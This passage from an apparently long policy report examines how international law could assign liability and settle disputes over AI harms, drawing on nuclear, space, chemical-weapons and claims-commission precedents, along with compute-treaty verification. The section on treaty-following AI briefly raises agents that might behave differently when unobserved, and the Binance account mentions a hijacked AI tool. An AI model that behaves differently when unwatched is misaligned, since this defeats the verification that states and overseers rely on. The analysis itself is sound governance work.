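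The court must also choose which law to apply, usually that of the place where the damage occurred, so the agent incident case would involve three laws. A shopkeeper who could not take payments for two days lost money, but she was not injured and still has all her property. English and American courts often reject claims for purely financial loss caused by someone else's carelessness. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California ruled against businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighbourhood. French law allows such claims more readily. Some victims could therefore lose before any expert has examined the software, even if others across the border win on the same facts. Oweke makes a similar complaint about AI regulation in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, arguing that diverging national rules make it harder to agree on who answers for cross-border harm.

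A new EU directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, and a court may presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if technical complexity makes this too hard to prove. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it would not help the shopkeeper either.

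Several companies may contribute to one AI product. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, patients can more easily hold the local company responsible than the American developer. Tran also mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but did not go ahead.

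The average loss is only $2,000, so most victims would need a group claim. If they won at home, they would have to collect abroad without the help of the 2019 Hague Convention.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company published an account of the theft a few days later, which The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) and Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, both describe:

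- In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold and move cryptocurrency.
- In September, a second engineer interviewed for a fake job and downloaded a malicious coding exercise. Binance's security software missed it.
- On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers.
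- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to move the money. Binance had to invent a procedure for revoking their access, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

Ori Segal, who runs a cybersecurity company, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element of the Binance hack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He also blamed an internal permission that was too broad.

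Suppose an outside company had supplied the AI tool and Binance sued the supplier. A court would normally ask whether the theft would have happened without the supplier's mistake. The supplier would argue that the hackers already controlled an engineer's computer and would have found another way to the wallets. Even if the theft depended on the AI tool, it also depended on the fake interview, the missed malware and the broad permission. Binance might also have saved some of the money by responding faster.

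Legal systems divide such a loss in different ways. Binance and other companies froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. If Binance recovers all of that, its loss is about $3.5 billion. A court that divides liability by fault and puts 20% on the supplier would award about $700 million. Elsewhere, each careless party can be liable for the whole loss and must then recover the others' shares itself. The court may first reduce the amount for the victim's own carelessness.

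Binance's customers avoided these arguments because the company said it would repay them. If it had been unable to, they would have had to decide whom to sue. The FBI blames the theft on a hacking group sponsored by North Korea, which denies any role. If the FBI is right, North Korea would be responsible under international law, but it has not consented to any international court hearing the case.

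### When a state answers for a private developer

A state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its control. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything done by rebels it had financed and trained, because it did not have effective control over the operations in question. Licensing or subsidising an AI company falls well short of that standard. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* likewise concludes that AI agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. The state would be responsible, however, if its own tax office or army were using the agent.

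A state can still be responsible for failing to supervise a private company. The duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju led the later stages of work on this subject at the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law. His *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) lists the steps the Commission identified in the 1990s, including authorising dangerous activities in advance, assessing their risk, and notifying and consulting the states likely to be harmed.

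Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, so a state that supervised a developer properly has not broken it even if the developer's system causes a disaster. In the agent incident case, the affected states would have a strong argument if the seller's home regulator had received reports of the same fault two months earlier and done nothing, despite having the power to order a repair. Their argument would be weak if nobody could have foreseen the failure.

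The duty may not cover this kind of harm. The Commission's final 2001 articles deal with the physical consequences of an activity, such as smoke or a flood, and a failed payment is not obviously physical. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace or only good practice.

The affected states would also have to prove causation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had acted. A state accused of supervising an AI developer badly could reply that proper supervision would have missed the fault.

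A poorer country that hosts a foreign developer's servers may know little about the models on them. The Commission faced a version of this problem after Bhopal. Under a 1989 draft, a state was accountable only if it knew, or had the means of knowing, that a dangerous activity was taking place on its territory. A later draft presumed that the state knew unless there was evidence to the contrary. As Pemmaraju explains, the presumption did not satisfy developing countries, which often could not assess risks that a multinational company controlled.

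The Commission also considered making states pay for harm even when they were not at fault. Some members objected that the activities were lawful. The official in charge of the drafts then proposed that the operator should be liable without fault, and the state only if it failed to exercise due diligence. States therefore have to pay for accidents they properly tried to prevent only where a treaty requires it.

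### When states have paid

#### Trail Smelter

From the 1920s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington state. The farmers could not easily sue, because Canadian courts would not hear claims over damage to foreign land. The two governments took over the dispute. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to the end of 1931, and in a 1935 treaty both countries agreed to let a tribunal decide the rest.

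In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the United States claimed about $2.1 million in further damages from Canada, and in 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is proved by clear and convincing evidence. It also limited the smelter's emissions.

In *Trail Smelter*, which lawyers often cite as the origin of the rule against cross-border harm, Canada had already agreed to pay for whatever damage the United States could prove. Canada also had its own reasons to want such a rule, since smoke from Detroit drifted into Ontario. The tribunal refused to compensate local businesses that suffered when the farmers became poorer, because it considered those losses too indirect. A tribunal might reject the shopkeepers' claims in the agent incident case for the same reason.

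#### Cosmos 954

In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up, and claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union. Canada relied partly on the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes the launching state liable without fault for damage on the ground. If the states cannot settle within a year, either can demand a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to be bound.

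In 1981 the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million over the crash of its satellite Cosmos 954, without admitting liability. The satellite was clearly Soviet, and the sum was small for a country that wanted to keep launching satellites. An AI incident may be much harder to trace. The Space Liability Convention also covers only death, injury, ill health and damage to property, so a similar treaty for AI would need a wider definition of damage to cover failed payments.

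#### Iran and the United States

Iran had a stronger reason to accept arbitration. The United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets during the hostage crisis. In the 1981 settlement, Iran recovered much of this money, and $1 billion went into a security account to pay awards to American claimants. Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million.

In return, the United States ended the claims against Iran in American courts and sent them to the new Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. The tribunal received about 1,000 private claims of $250,000 or more and about 2,800 smaller ones. It has ordered Iran to pay Americans more than $2.5 billion. Iran settled most of the small claims in 1990 by paying a lump sum of $105 million, which an American commission divided.

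The account mattered as much as the tribunal because it spared claimants from having to look for Iranian property around the world. But its balance fell below the minimum in 1992, and in 2000 the tribunal held that Iran had broken its promise to replenish the account.

#### The UN Compensation Commission

After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the UN Security Council declared it liable for the losses its invasion had caused, and Iraq accepted this as a condition of the 1991 ceasefire. The Council then created a commission to handle the claims and took a share of Iraq's oil revenue, initially up to 30%, to pay them.

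The commission received about 2.7 million claims for a total of $352.5 billion. It awarded $52.4 billion, about 15% of the amount claimed, on roughly 1.5 million claims, and made the last payment in 2022. Because it could not hold millions of hearings, it let people who had fled Iraq or Kuwait claim a fixed sum, usually $2,500, with simple proof of departure. For larger claims, it used computer matching, sampling and statistics. It gave individuals priority over companies and governments, and first paid them in 1994.

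Such a system would suit 200,000 similar losses from an AI failure. But the Iraq system depended on the country's military defeat and on control over its main source of income, and a state with a Security Council veto would never have to accept one like it.

### Flight MH17

In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. According to the American Society of International Law, they relied on the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which prohibits using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

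Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025) reports that Russia took part in the case for two years, then left in June 2024 and denied that the ICAO Council had jurisdiction. The Council continued without Russia and found against it in May 2025. ICAO (2025) described this as the first time its Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. The Netherlands and Australia had asked the Council to order negotiations, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). Australian Aviation's *Russia ordered to pay reparations for MH17 attack* reports that the Council ordered Russia to negotiate full reparations.

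Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, arguing that the convention does not apply in an armed conflict (The Moscow Times, *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling*, 2025). It also said that appealing did not mean it recognised the Council's actions (Australian Aviation, *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*). In November 2026 its foreign ministry said that the appeal had reached the merits and that the Council's decision was frozen in the meantime (Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026).

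Russia has paid the families nothing. Unlike Iran in 1981, it could not recover its frozen assets by agreeing to this process, and accepting the finding would have undermined its account of the war. Other pressure has had little visible effect. The European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible in July 2025, and Eurojust, the EU's agency for criminal justice cooperation, has since analysed the judgment for prosecutors. EJIL: Talk!'s *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (2026) describes proposals that European parliamentarians adopted in September 2026 to secure payment of that court's awards against Russia. In November 2026 Russia did not stand for the ICAO Council after Ukraine, the United States and European states took a joint position, according to the Ukrainian agency УНН's *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026).

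### How nuclear treaties divide the bill

Governments dealt with the cost of nuclear accidents in advance. In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them and insurers would not cover the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee. Two treaties followed. The Paris Convention of 1960 is mostly for western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to all countries.

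Both treaties channel liability to the operator of the reactor, so victims claim against the operator and nobody else. They do not have to prove that the operator was careless or find out whether a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. The operator must carry insurance. Claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, even if the victims live elsewhere. Both treaties also set deadlines for claims, which under the Paris Convention are now 30 years for personal injury and 10 years for most other damage.

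In exchange, the treaties let countries cap what the operator owes. Tran describes three layers of money under the Paris Convention and a supplementary treaty: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's country and €300 million from all the member states together, for a total of €1.5 billion. If an accident cost €2 billion, the victims would be €500 million short unless the country had set a higher limit or added its own money.

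The caps may be far too low for the worst accidents. Japan did not cap the liability of the company that ran the Fukushima plant, and compensation after the 2011 accident has passed ¥10 trillion, dozens of times the European total. The United States has a larger pool, about $16 billion, because the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds one operator's insurance.

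A liability treaty also does not bind a state that has not joined it. The Soviet Union belonged to neither nuclear liability convention when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to the other countries where the fallout landed.

### Could AI have a similar system?

Tran suggests that a system for AI would probably have several layers too, including liability that does not depend on fault, insurance, pooled funds and some risk-sharing between states. Tran deliberately does not propose a specific design, but also discusses the no-fault scheme for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines supplied through the Covax programme, which paid people in poorer countries without a lawsuit.

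Channelling would remove many of the arguments that Binance and its imagined supplier would have had, but someone has to choose which company pays. A nuclear operator is usually large and controls its plant, whereas a start-up that sells an AI agent may have built it on another company's model and have almost no money. The model's developer can afford more insurance but may not know how its customers use the model. As Tran points out, high insurance requirements could also shut out companies in poorer countries, and states would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

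One compromise would be to channel claims to the agent's seller up to a fixed amount of insurance, and above that to a pool of large developers. If the seller carried $100 million in insurance and ten developers each owed up to $30 million after a serious incident, $400 million would be available, exactly enough for the agent incident case. The developers would then have a reason to check who builds on their models, but they might also refuse small customers.

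The treaty would also have to deal with attacks. Tran notes that no nuclear convention excuses an operator because terrorists caused the accident. Article 9 of the Paris Convention does excuse the operator if an armed conflict or civil war directly caused the accident, though Tran reads the convention as refusing that excuse too. For AI this exception could be very broad, because a seller would try to describe any hijacking by a foreign government's hackers as an act of conflict.

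Another objection is that if governments guarantee the top layer, companies keep the profits from risky systems while taxpayers cover the largest losses. Tran finds this harder to justify than public support for vaccines, because private companies build most AI for profit.

Tran's main doubt about a treaty is political. The United States and China compete over AI and distrust each other, and each may prefer to let other countries bear some of the risk. China also stayed outside both nuclear conventions. These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty will come soon, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Space Liability Convention during the Cold War. Agreement was easier then because there were few launches and governments carried them out themselves. A first AI treaty could be similarly narrow, covering only cases where payment systems, power grids or hospitals are attacked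 or fail, and it could start with countries that already trust each other's regulators.

### The agent incident case by three routes

Suppose the $400 million loss falls on 100,000 victims in country A, 60,000 in country B and 40,000 in country C, and the average loss per victim is $2,000 in each country. The seller has $250 million, including its insurance.

#### National suits

Country A allows one lawsuit on behalf of every victim. In country B, victims have to sign up, and a quarter do. Country C's law does not compensate purely financial loss. The courts therefore award $200 million in A, $30 million in B and nothing in C. The seller loses its appeals, and its home courts agree to enforce both judgments. Lawyers and the investors who financed the cases take 30%. The remaining $161 million provides $1,400 each for 115,000 people, while the other 85,000 get nothing.

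#### A claim against the seller's home state

The three governments accuse the seller's home state of ignoring warnings about the agent. If that state does not consent to a court's jurisdiction, they can only negotiate with it. It might also object that the victims should have sued in its courts first, although the International Law Commission would make an exception for people who had no relevant connection with the state before the injury.

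Suppose the home state settles for half the loss, about the same share of Canada's claim that the Soviet Union paid. The $200 million goes to the three governments, which may not have to pass it on to the victims. If they pass on all of it, victims get an average of $1,000 each. The home state's taxpayers pay for the settlement unless the state can recover the money from the seller.

If the case went to judgment instead, it could take many years. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice in 1999 over Uganda's invasion and occupation of Congolese territory. The Court awarded the Congo $325 million in 2022, and Uganda began paying that year.

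#### A claims commission

All four governments could agree on a commission and end the lawsuits, as the United States did with claims against Iran. The seller puts in its $250 million and its home state adds $50 million. Administration costs $15 million, and 190,000 people file valid claims. They share the remaining $285 million, an average of $1,500 each.

The commission would have to process claims in bulk. If its staff spent two hours on every claim, they would need about 400,000 hours, or more than 200 years of work for one person. It could match claims against bank records, pay fixed sums for small losses and examine only the large ones individually.

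| Route | Who pays | Who is paid | First payment | Average payment | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National suits | Seller and its insurer | 115,000 people in A and B | About year 6 | $1,400 | 40% |
| Claim between states | Seller's home state | Three governments, then up to 200,000 people | Perhaps year 10 | $1,000 | 50% |
| Claims commission | Seller, its insurer and its home state | 190,000 people in all three countries | About year 3 | $1,500 | 71% |

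The dates are guesses, though the third matches the time the UN Compensation Commission took to make its first payments. The result also depends heavily on how much money the seller has. If it had only $40 million, the lawsuits would bring the 115,000 claimants about $240 each, and the commission would pay about $395 unless the home state contributed more. The claim between states would still be worth $1,000 per victim, because the home state pays it.

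The commission looks best for most victims, but the seller and its home state would have to agree to it. The seller might join to escape lawsuits in three countries. The home state might contribute if the other governments threatened to keep its AI companies out of their markets. Those governments could also freeze the seller's local bank accounts early, if their law allowed it, so that there was money to bargain over. The United States did this with Iranian assets.

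## Disputes between states over compliance and verification

In the inspection case, the other treaty members want to know whether one state is secretly training a more powerful AI model and, if it is, they want it to stop before the training is finished. A claims commission can distribute money after a disaster, but compensation years later would be of little use to them. They need a forum that works quickly even though the accused state controls most of the evidence.

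### Four questions in one dispute

The finding that a state used 40% more computing power than it declared raises four separate questions.

| Question | In the inspection case | Who can best answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | What were the extra chips doing? | Technical experts |
| What does the rule mean? | Does running a finished model to write training data count as training? | Judges or arbitrators |
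| Did inspectors get the access the treaty promises? | May the state withhold records from a military site? | Experts on the facts, judges on the right of access |
| What response does the treaty allow? | Can the others demand a shutdown or impose sanctions? | A political body chooses, and judges check the limits |

A panel of lawyers would need engineers' help to compare electricity readings with records of the work, but engineers have no special insight into what the member states meant by "training".

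Political bodies are better at choosing a response, because sanctions work only if governments are willing to apply them. But those governments may want to protect an ally or hurt a rival, so they are poor judges of the facts.

Inspectors' access is usually the most urgent question. If inspectors have to wait for a ruling before they enter a building, the inspected state has time to delete records or move chips. A treaty can reduce this risk by requiring the state to admit inspectors first and letting it challenge their right to enter afterwards.

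Splitting the work between several bodies also gives the accused state a new way to delay the case, by insisting that the dispute belongs before another body.

### How existing treaties divide the work

#### Chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a state that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask it for an explanation, and the other state must give one within 10 days. The first state can also ask the 41-member Executive Council to help clarify the matter.

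The strongest tool is a challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory. The Council has 12 hours to stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, which requires a three-quarters majority (31 votes). The inspected state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but may cover equipment and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets. An AI treaty could not copy the rule on covering equipment and logging off computers, because much of the evidence would be on the computers.

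In the convention's first 28 years, no state requested a challenge inspection. A state that requests one may have to reveal how it got its information, and it looks foolish if inspectors find nothing.

In 2020, investigators under the Chemical Weapons Convention concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in 2017. The convention's member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. They can also refer serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Two states may take a legal disagreement to the International Court of Justice if both agree.

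#### Nuclear safeguards

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Their findings go to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, which can report a state to the Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement allows its Board of Governors to act without proof that a state diverted nuclear material, if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, so that a state unable to account for its chips would face consequences even if nobody could prove it had trained a forbidden model.

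The agreement sends other unresolved disputes about its meaning to an arbitral tribunal, except those over the Board's findings on diversion. States have therefore accepted arbitration over nuclear safeguards, but not over diversion, which matters most to their security.

In June 2025 the IAEA Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The Board cannot authorise force, but governments can cite its findings when they act on their own.

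#### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days on access to a suspicious site, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven more days to decide, by at least five votes, what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days.

For other complaints, the deal allowed about 35 days of talks and an optional, non-binding opinion from a three-member advisory board. The complaining state could then go to the Security Council. UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back.

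France, Germany and the UK started this process on 28 August 2025. The Council did not vote to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September. Iran, China and Russia called the move invalid, arguing among other things that the Europeans had not completed the deal's own dispute procedure. The deal gave no court the power to decide whether they were right. An automatic penalty can avoid a veto, but somebody must still rule on whether a state has triggered it properly.

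#### The Indus Waters Treaty

The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan comes closest to matching each question with a suitable decision-maker. It gives Pakistan most of the water from three rivers that reach it through Indian-controlled territory and sets design rules for the hydroelectric plants India may build on them. A commission with one member from each country discusses any question first. If the commissioners cannot agree, a neutral expert, who must be an engineer, decides matters on a technical list, and a court of arbitration handles legal disputes.

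In 2016 India and Pakistan disagreed about the design of two plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. India asked for a neutral expert, while Pakistan wanted a court of arbitration. The World Bank, which helps with appointments, paused both requests that December and resumed both in 2022. India boycotted the court, which held in 2023 that it could continue without India. In January 2025 the neutral expert held that he too could decide the points before him.

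After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India blamed Pakistan and put the treaty "in abeyance". The court ruled in June that it could still decide the pending case. In August it ruled that India must generally let the rivers flow for Pakistan's use, and that new plants must follow the treaty's design rules rather than India's own view of best engineering practice. India rejected both rulings.

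India and Pakistan lost about six years to an argument over who should decide their dispute. An AI treaty could name one official to assign questions to the experts or the tribunal within days, and let both work at the same time. These provisions would not have helped Pakistan enforce a ruling, because the court could rule without India's participation but could not make India comply.

### What AI agreements provide

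The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, has a much weaker procedure than any of these. Under Article 29, states are to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, including through the conference of member states. No tribunal has power over a state that refuses to take part. The convention also excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect national security, so it would probably not cover a secret military training run.

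#### Article XI of the superintelligence draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far more detailed procedure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

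Under Article XI, a state that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is not good enough, the accusing state can ask the agreement's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The Council can then require more monitoring, make the accused state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's decision and does not provide for a court or arbitrators.

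Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless 31 states vote to stop it. Under their draft AI agreement, every member of the Council must agree to an inspection. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres.

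The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a two-member council on which either the United States or China can block an inspection. To compensate, it lets both countries run their own verification with access to all the data that the agreement's technical staff collect. A state could then become certain that the other was cheating and still be unable to get a formal inspection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem with a 15-seat council that can approve an inspection by majority vote. However, the two-member council would be quicker to assemble, and Washington and Beijing may refuse to join without a veto.

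Article XII allows a state to take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres, if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. The Council reviews them, but a state does not need its approval beforehand.

Scher and colleagues argue that writing these rules down would deter violations and make abuse easier to identify. They hope that Article XI is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before acting, but it has no deadline and allows a veto, which makes that less likely. Another difficulty is that the UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack and takes priority over other treaties. Many governments would deny that a training run is an armed attack, and a country that never joined the agreement would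 not have accepted Article XII.

#### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes preventing some violations by designing a government's AI agents to follow its instructions except where an action would break a specified treaty. For example, an agent managing a state's data centres would refuse to start a training run that exceeded the treaty's cap.

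The agent would still have to decide what counts as training. Two governments' agents might choose different but defensible answers, each favoring its own government. The paper therefore suggests a special tribunal whose interpretations all the agents would follow. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance, which would suit a treaty whose members cannot wait two years for an answer.

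Other states would have to check that a government was using the approved agent, and that the agent also behaved well when no one was watching. *Treaty-Following AI* accepts that current agents are probably too unreliable for this role. It also argues that a state should be responsible for its agents' violations, partly because the state supplies their computing power and can switch them off. A treaty could remove any doubt by expressly making each state responsible for the agents it uses.

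### What inspectors can measure

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even then.

Some verification could start immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with access to a data centre could count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One promising method is to limit the data that can pass between groups of chips. A slow connection can carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that the groups need to train a model together. Most other methods need years of development.

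*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If several sources supported the same conclusion, a tribunal could rely on them more confidently than on any one alone.

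#### How an honest state can look guilty

An electricity meter can show how long a chip was on, but not how much work it did. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip may perform anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of the operations it is theoretically capable of. Inspectors can estimate the time that a declared job should have taken:

- chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × share of that maximum achieved)

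Suppose the meters show 1.4 million chip-hours. Inspectors assume that the chips ran at 50% of their maximum speed, so the declared work should have needed only 1 million. The other 400,000 chip-hours look like undeclared work. But if badly written software held the chips to about 36%, the declared work took all 1.4 million chip-hours and the state hid nothing.

Inspectors can reduce uncertainty by rerunning part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. They can also compare the pattern of electricity use with the pattern that work normally produces. A finding should still include a range and the assumptions behind it, because a single figure such as 40% would give a tribunal false confidence.

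Baker and colleagues suggest that when findings are ambiguous, other states could ask the suspected state for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site more closely and demand more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, they could require the suspected state to switch off its chips while the investigation continues. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to deter a state from hiding one large violation among many small ambiguities. Arbitrators would find it hard to justify a penalty for an unproven breach unless the treaty made failing to account for chips a breach in itself.

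### The inspection case day by day

Suppose again that the state declared training equal to 80% of the cap, so the excess is another 32% of the cap. This time, the state admits using the extra computing power but denies using it for training. The records that could prove its claim are at a separate military site, where inspectors have no automatic right of entry.

#### Under Article XI

Another member notifies the state on day 0. The state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and gives its explanation on day 5. On day 6 the accuser asks for a challenge inspection. Nothing obliges the Council to act quickly, but if it agrees on day 10, the state must open the site within 24 hours, so the inspectors enter on day 11. They report on day 18, and the Council rules on day 25.

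The inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded work and find that a quarter of the excess (8% of the cap) went to answering questions from ordinary users. Half of it (16% of the cap) went to using a finished model to write training data for the next one. The system deleted the records for the remaining quarter of the excess after a week.

Whether the state broke the cap now depends on two legal questions: whether writing training data counts as training, and who bears the risk of the missing records.

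| Total training, as a share of the cap | Writing data is not training | Writing data is training |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser must prove what the chips did | 80% | 96% |
| The state must account for every chip | 88% | 104% |

The state is in breach only if it loses on both questions. Further engineering work will not settle either one, and Article XI leaves them to governments that may already have taken sides. If the accused state sits on the Council, it can veto the inspection on day 10 and prevent the case from reaching these questions.

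The records did not have to be deleted. Baker and colleagues mention keeping usage data for only a few days as one way to protect privacy, but they estimate that storing it for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. A treaty could allow short storage periods in normal times and forbid deletion once a complaint arrives.

#### Under an arbitration clause

Suppose the treaty instead requires 60 days of negotiation and then allows arbitration. The *Arctic Sunrise* case gives a realistic idea of how long the arbitration could take. Russia seized a Greenpeace ship in 2013, and the Netherlands began arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that October. Forty-nine days later, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court, ordered Russia to release the ship and crew. The arbitrators had not yet started work, and they found against Russia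 about 22 months after the arbitration began. Russia took no part in either proceeding, but it released the crew and the ship before the award and paid €2.7 million in a 2019 settlement.

At the same pace, the inspection case would produce an interim order around day 109 and an award around day 740. The arbitrators could answer both legal questions impartially, but by then the chips would have been running for two years.

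#### Faster than a ruling

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type of AI chip, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for their ban. Larger clusters would need proportionally less time. The table assumes that the run starts on day 0 and that the chips are equally efficient in every cluster.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Article XI by then | Arbitration by then |
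|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | No reply due yet | Negotiation |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Inspectors have just arrived | Negotiation |
| 100 | 117 days | Council has ruled | Interim order issued |
| 16 | 2 years | Council has ruled | Award about 10 days away |

Article XI is quick enough to interrupt a training run that uses thousands of chips for several months, the kind Baker and colleagues had in mind. It is too slow to stop a smaller run that a large data centre finishes over a weekend, after which the other states have to look for copies of the model.

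Only an automatic measure would be fast enough. Article VII of the same draft requires a state to switch off chips whenever the agreement's technical body decides that it cannot tell what the chips are doing. That decision does not appear to need the Council's consent. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day, or $12 million by day 25. A government could afford that, but switching off a million chips would cost $1.2 billion over the same period.

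A rival might also make false accusations just to slow a competitor down. The treaty could require an accuser to deposit part of the cost and forfeit it if the complaint proves baseless. Arbitrators would be well suited to deciding whether the deposit is forfeited, because that question concerns money and is not urgent.

### When states dispute the yardstick

A limit on computing power only roughly limits what AI can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to limit capability directly. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) covers the proposal and Anthropic's reply.

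OpenAI measures its models on internal computer code that it keeps out of their training. It reports the result as "loss", the logarithm of perplexity. A lower loss means the model predicts text better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics once loss reached about 0.76. Under the proposal, AI companies would not go below an agreed loss until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a specified milestone.

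Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that each company tests on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. He also warned that a limit on pretraining, the first stage of training, would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, but a limit based on loss alone would not distinguish between them because both have a loss of about 0.904 after pretraining.

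The proposal concerns companies, but governments could write something similar into a treaty. Suppose two states agree that nobody may train a model with a loss below 0.70. One state's leading company reports 0.72 on its own code, while the other state's experts test the same model on different code and get 0.68. Both measurements may be accurate, so unless the treaty specifies the test, the arbitrators have to decide which test the states meant.

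A neutral body could write a new test each time and keep it secret until the measurement. But the company would have to either let outsiders run its unreleased model or run the test itself and see the questions. OpenAI's proposal does not name an outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply discusses placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

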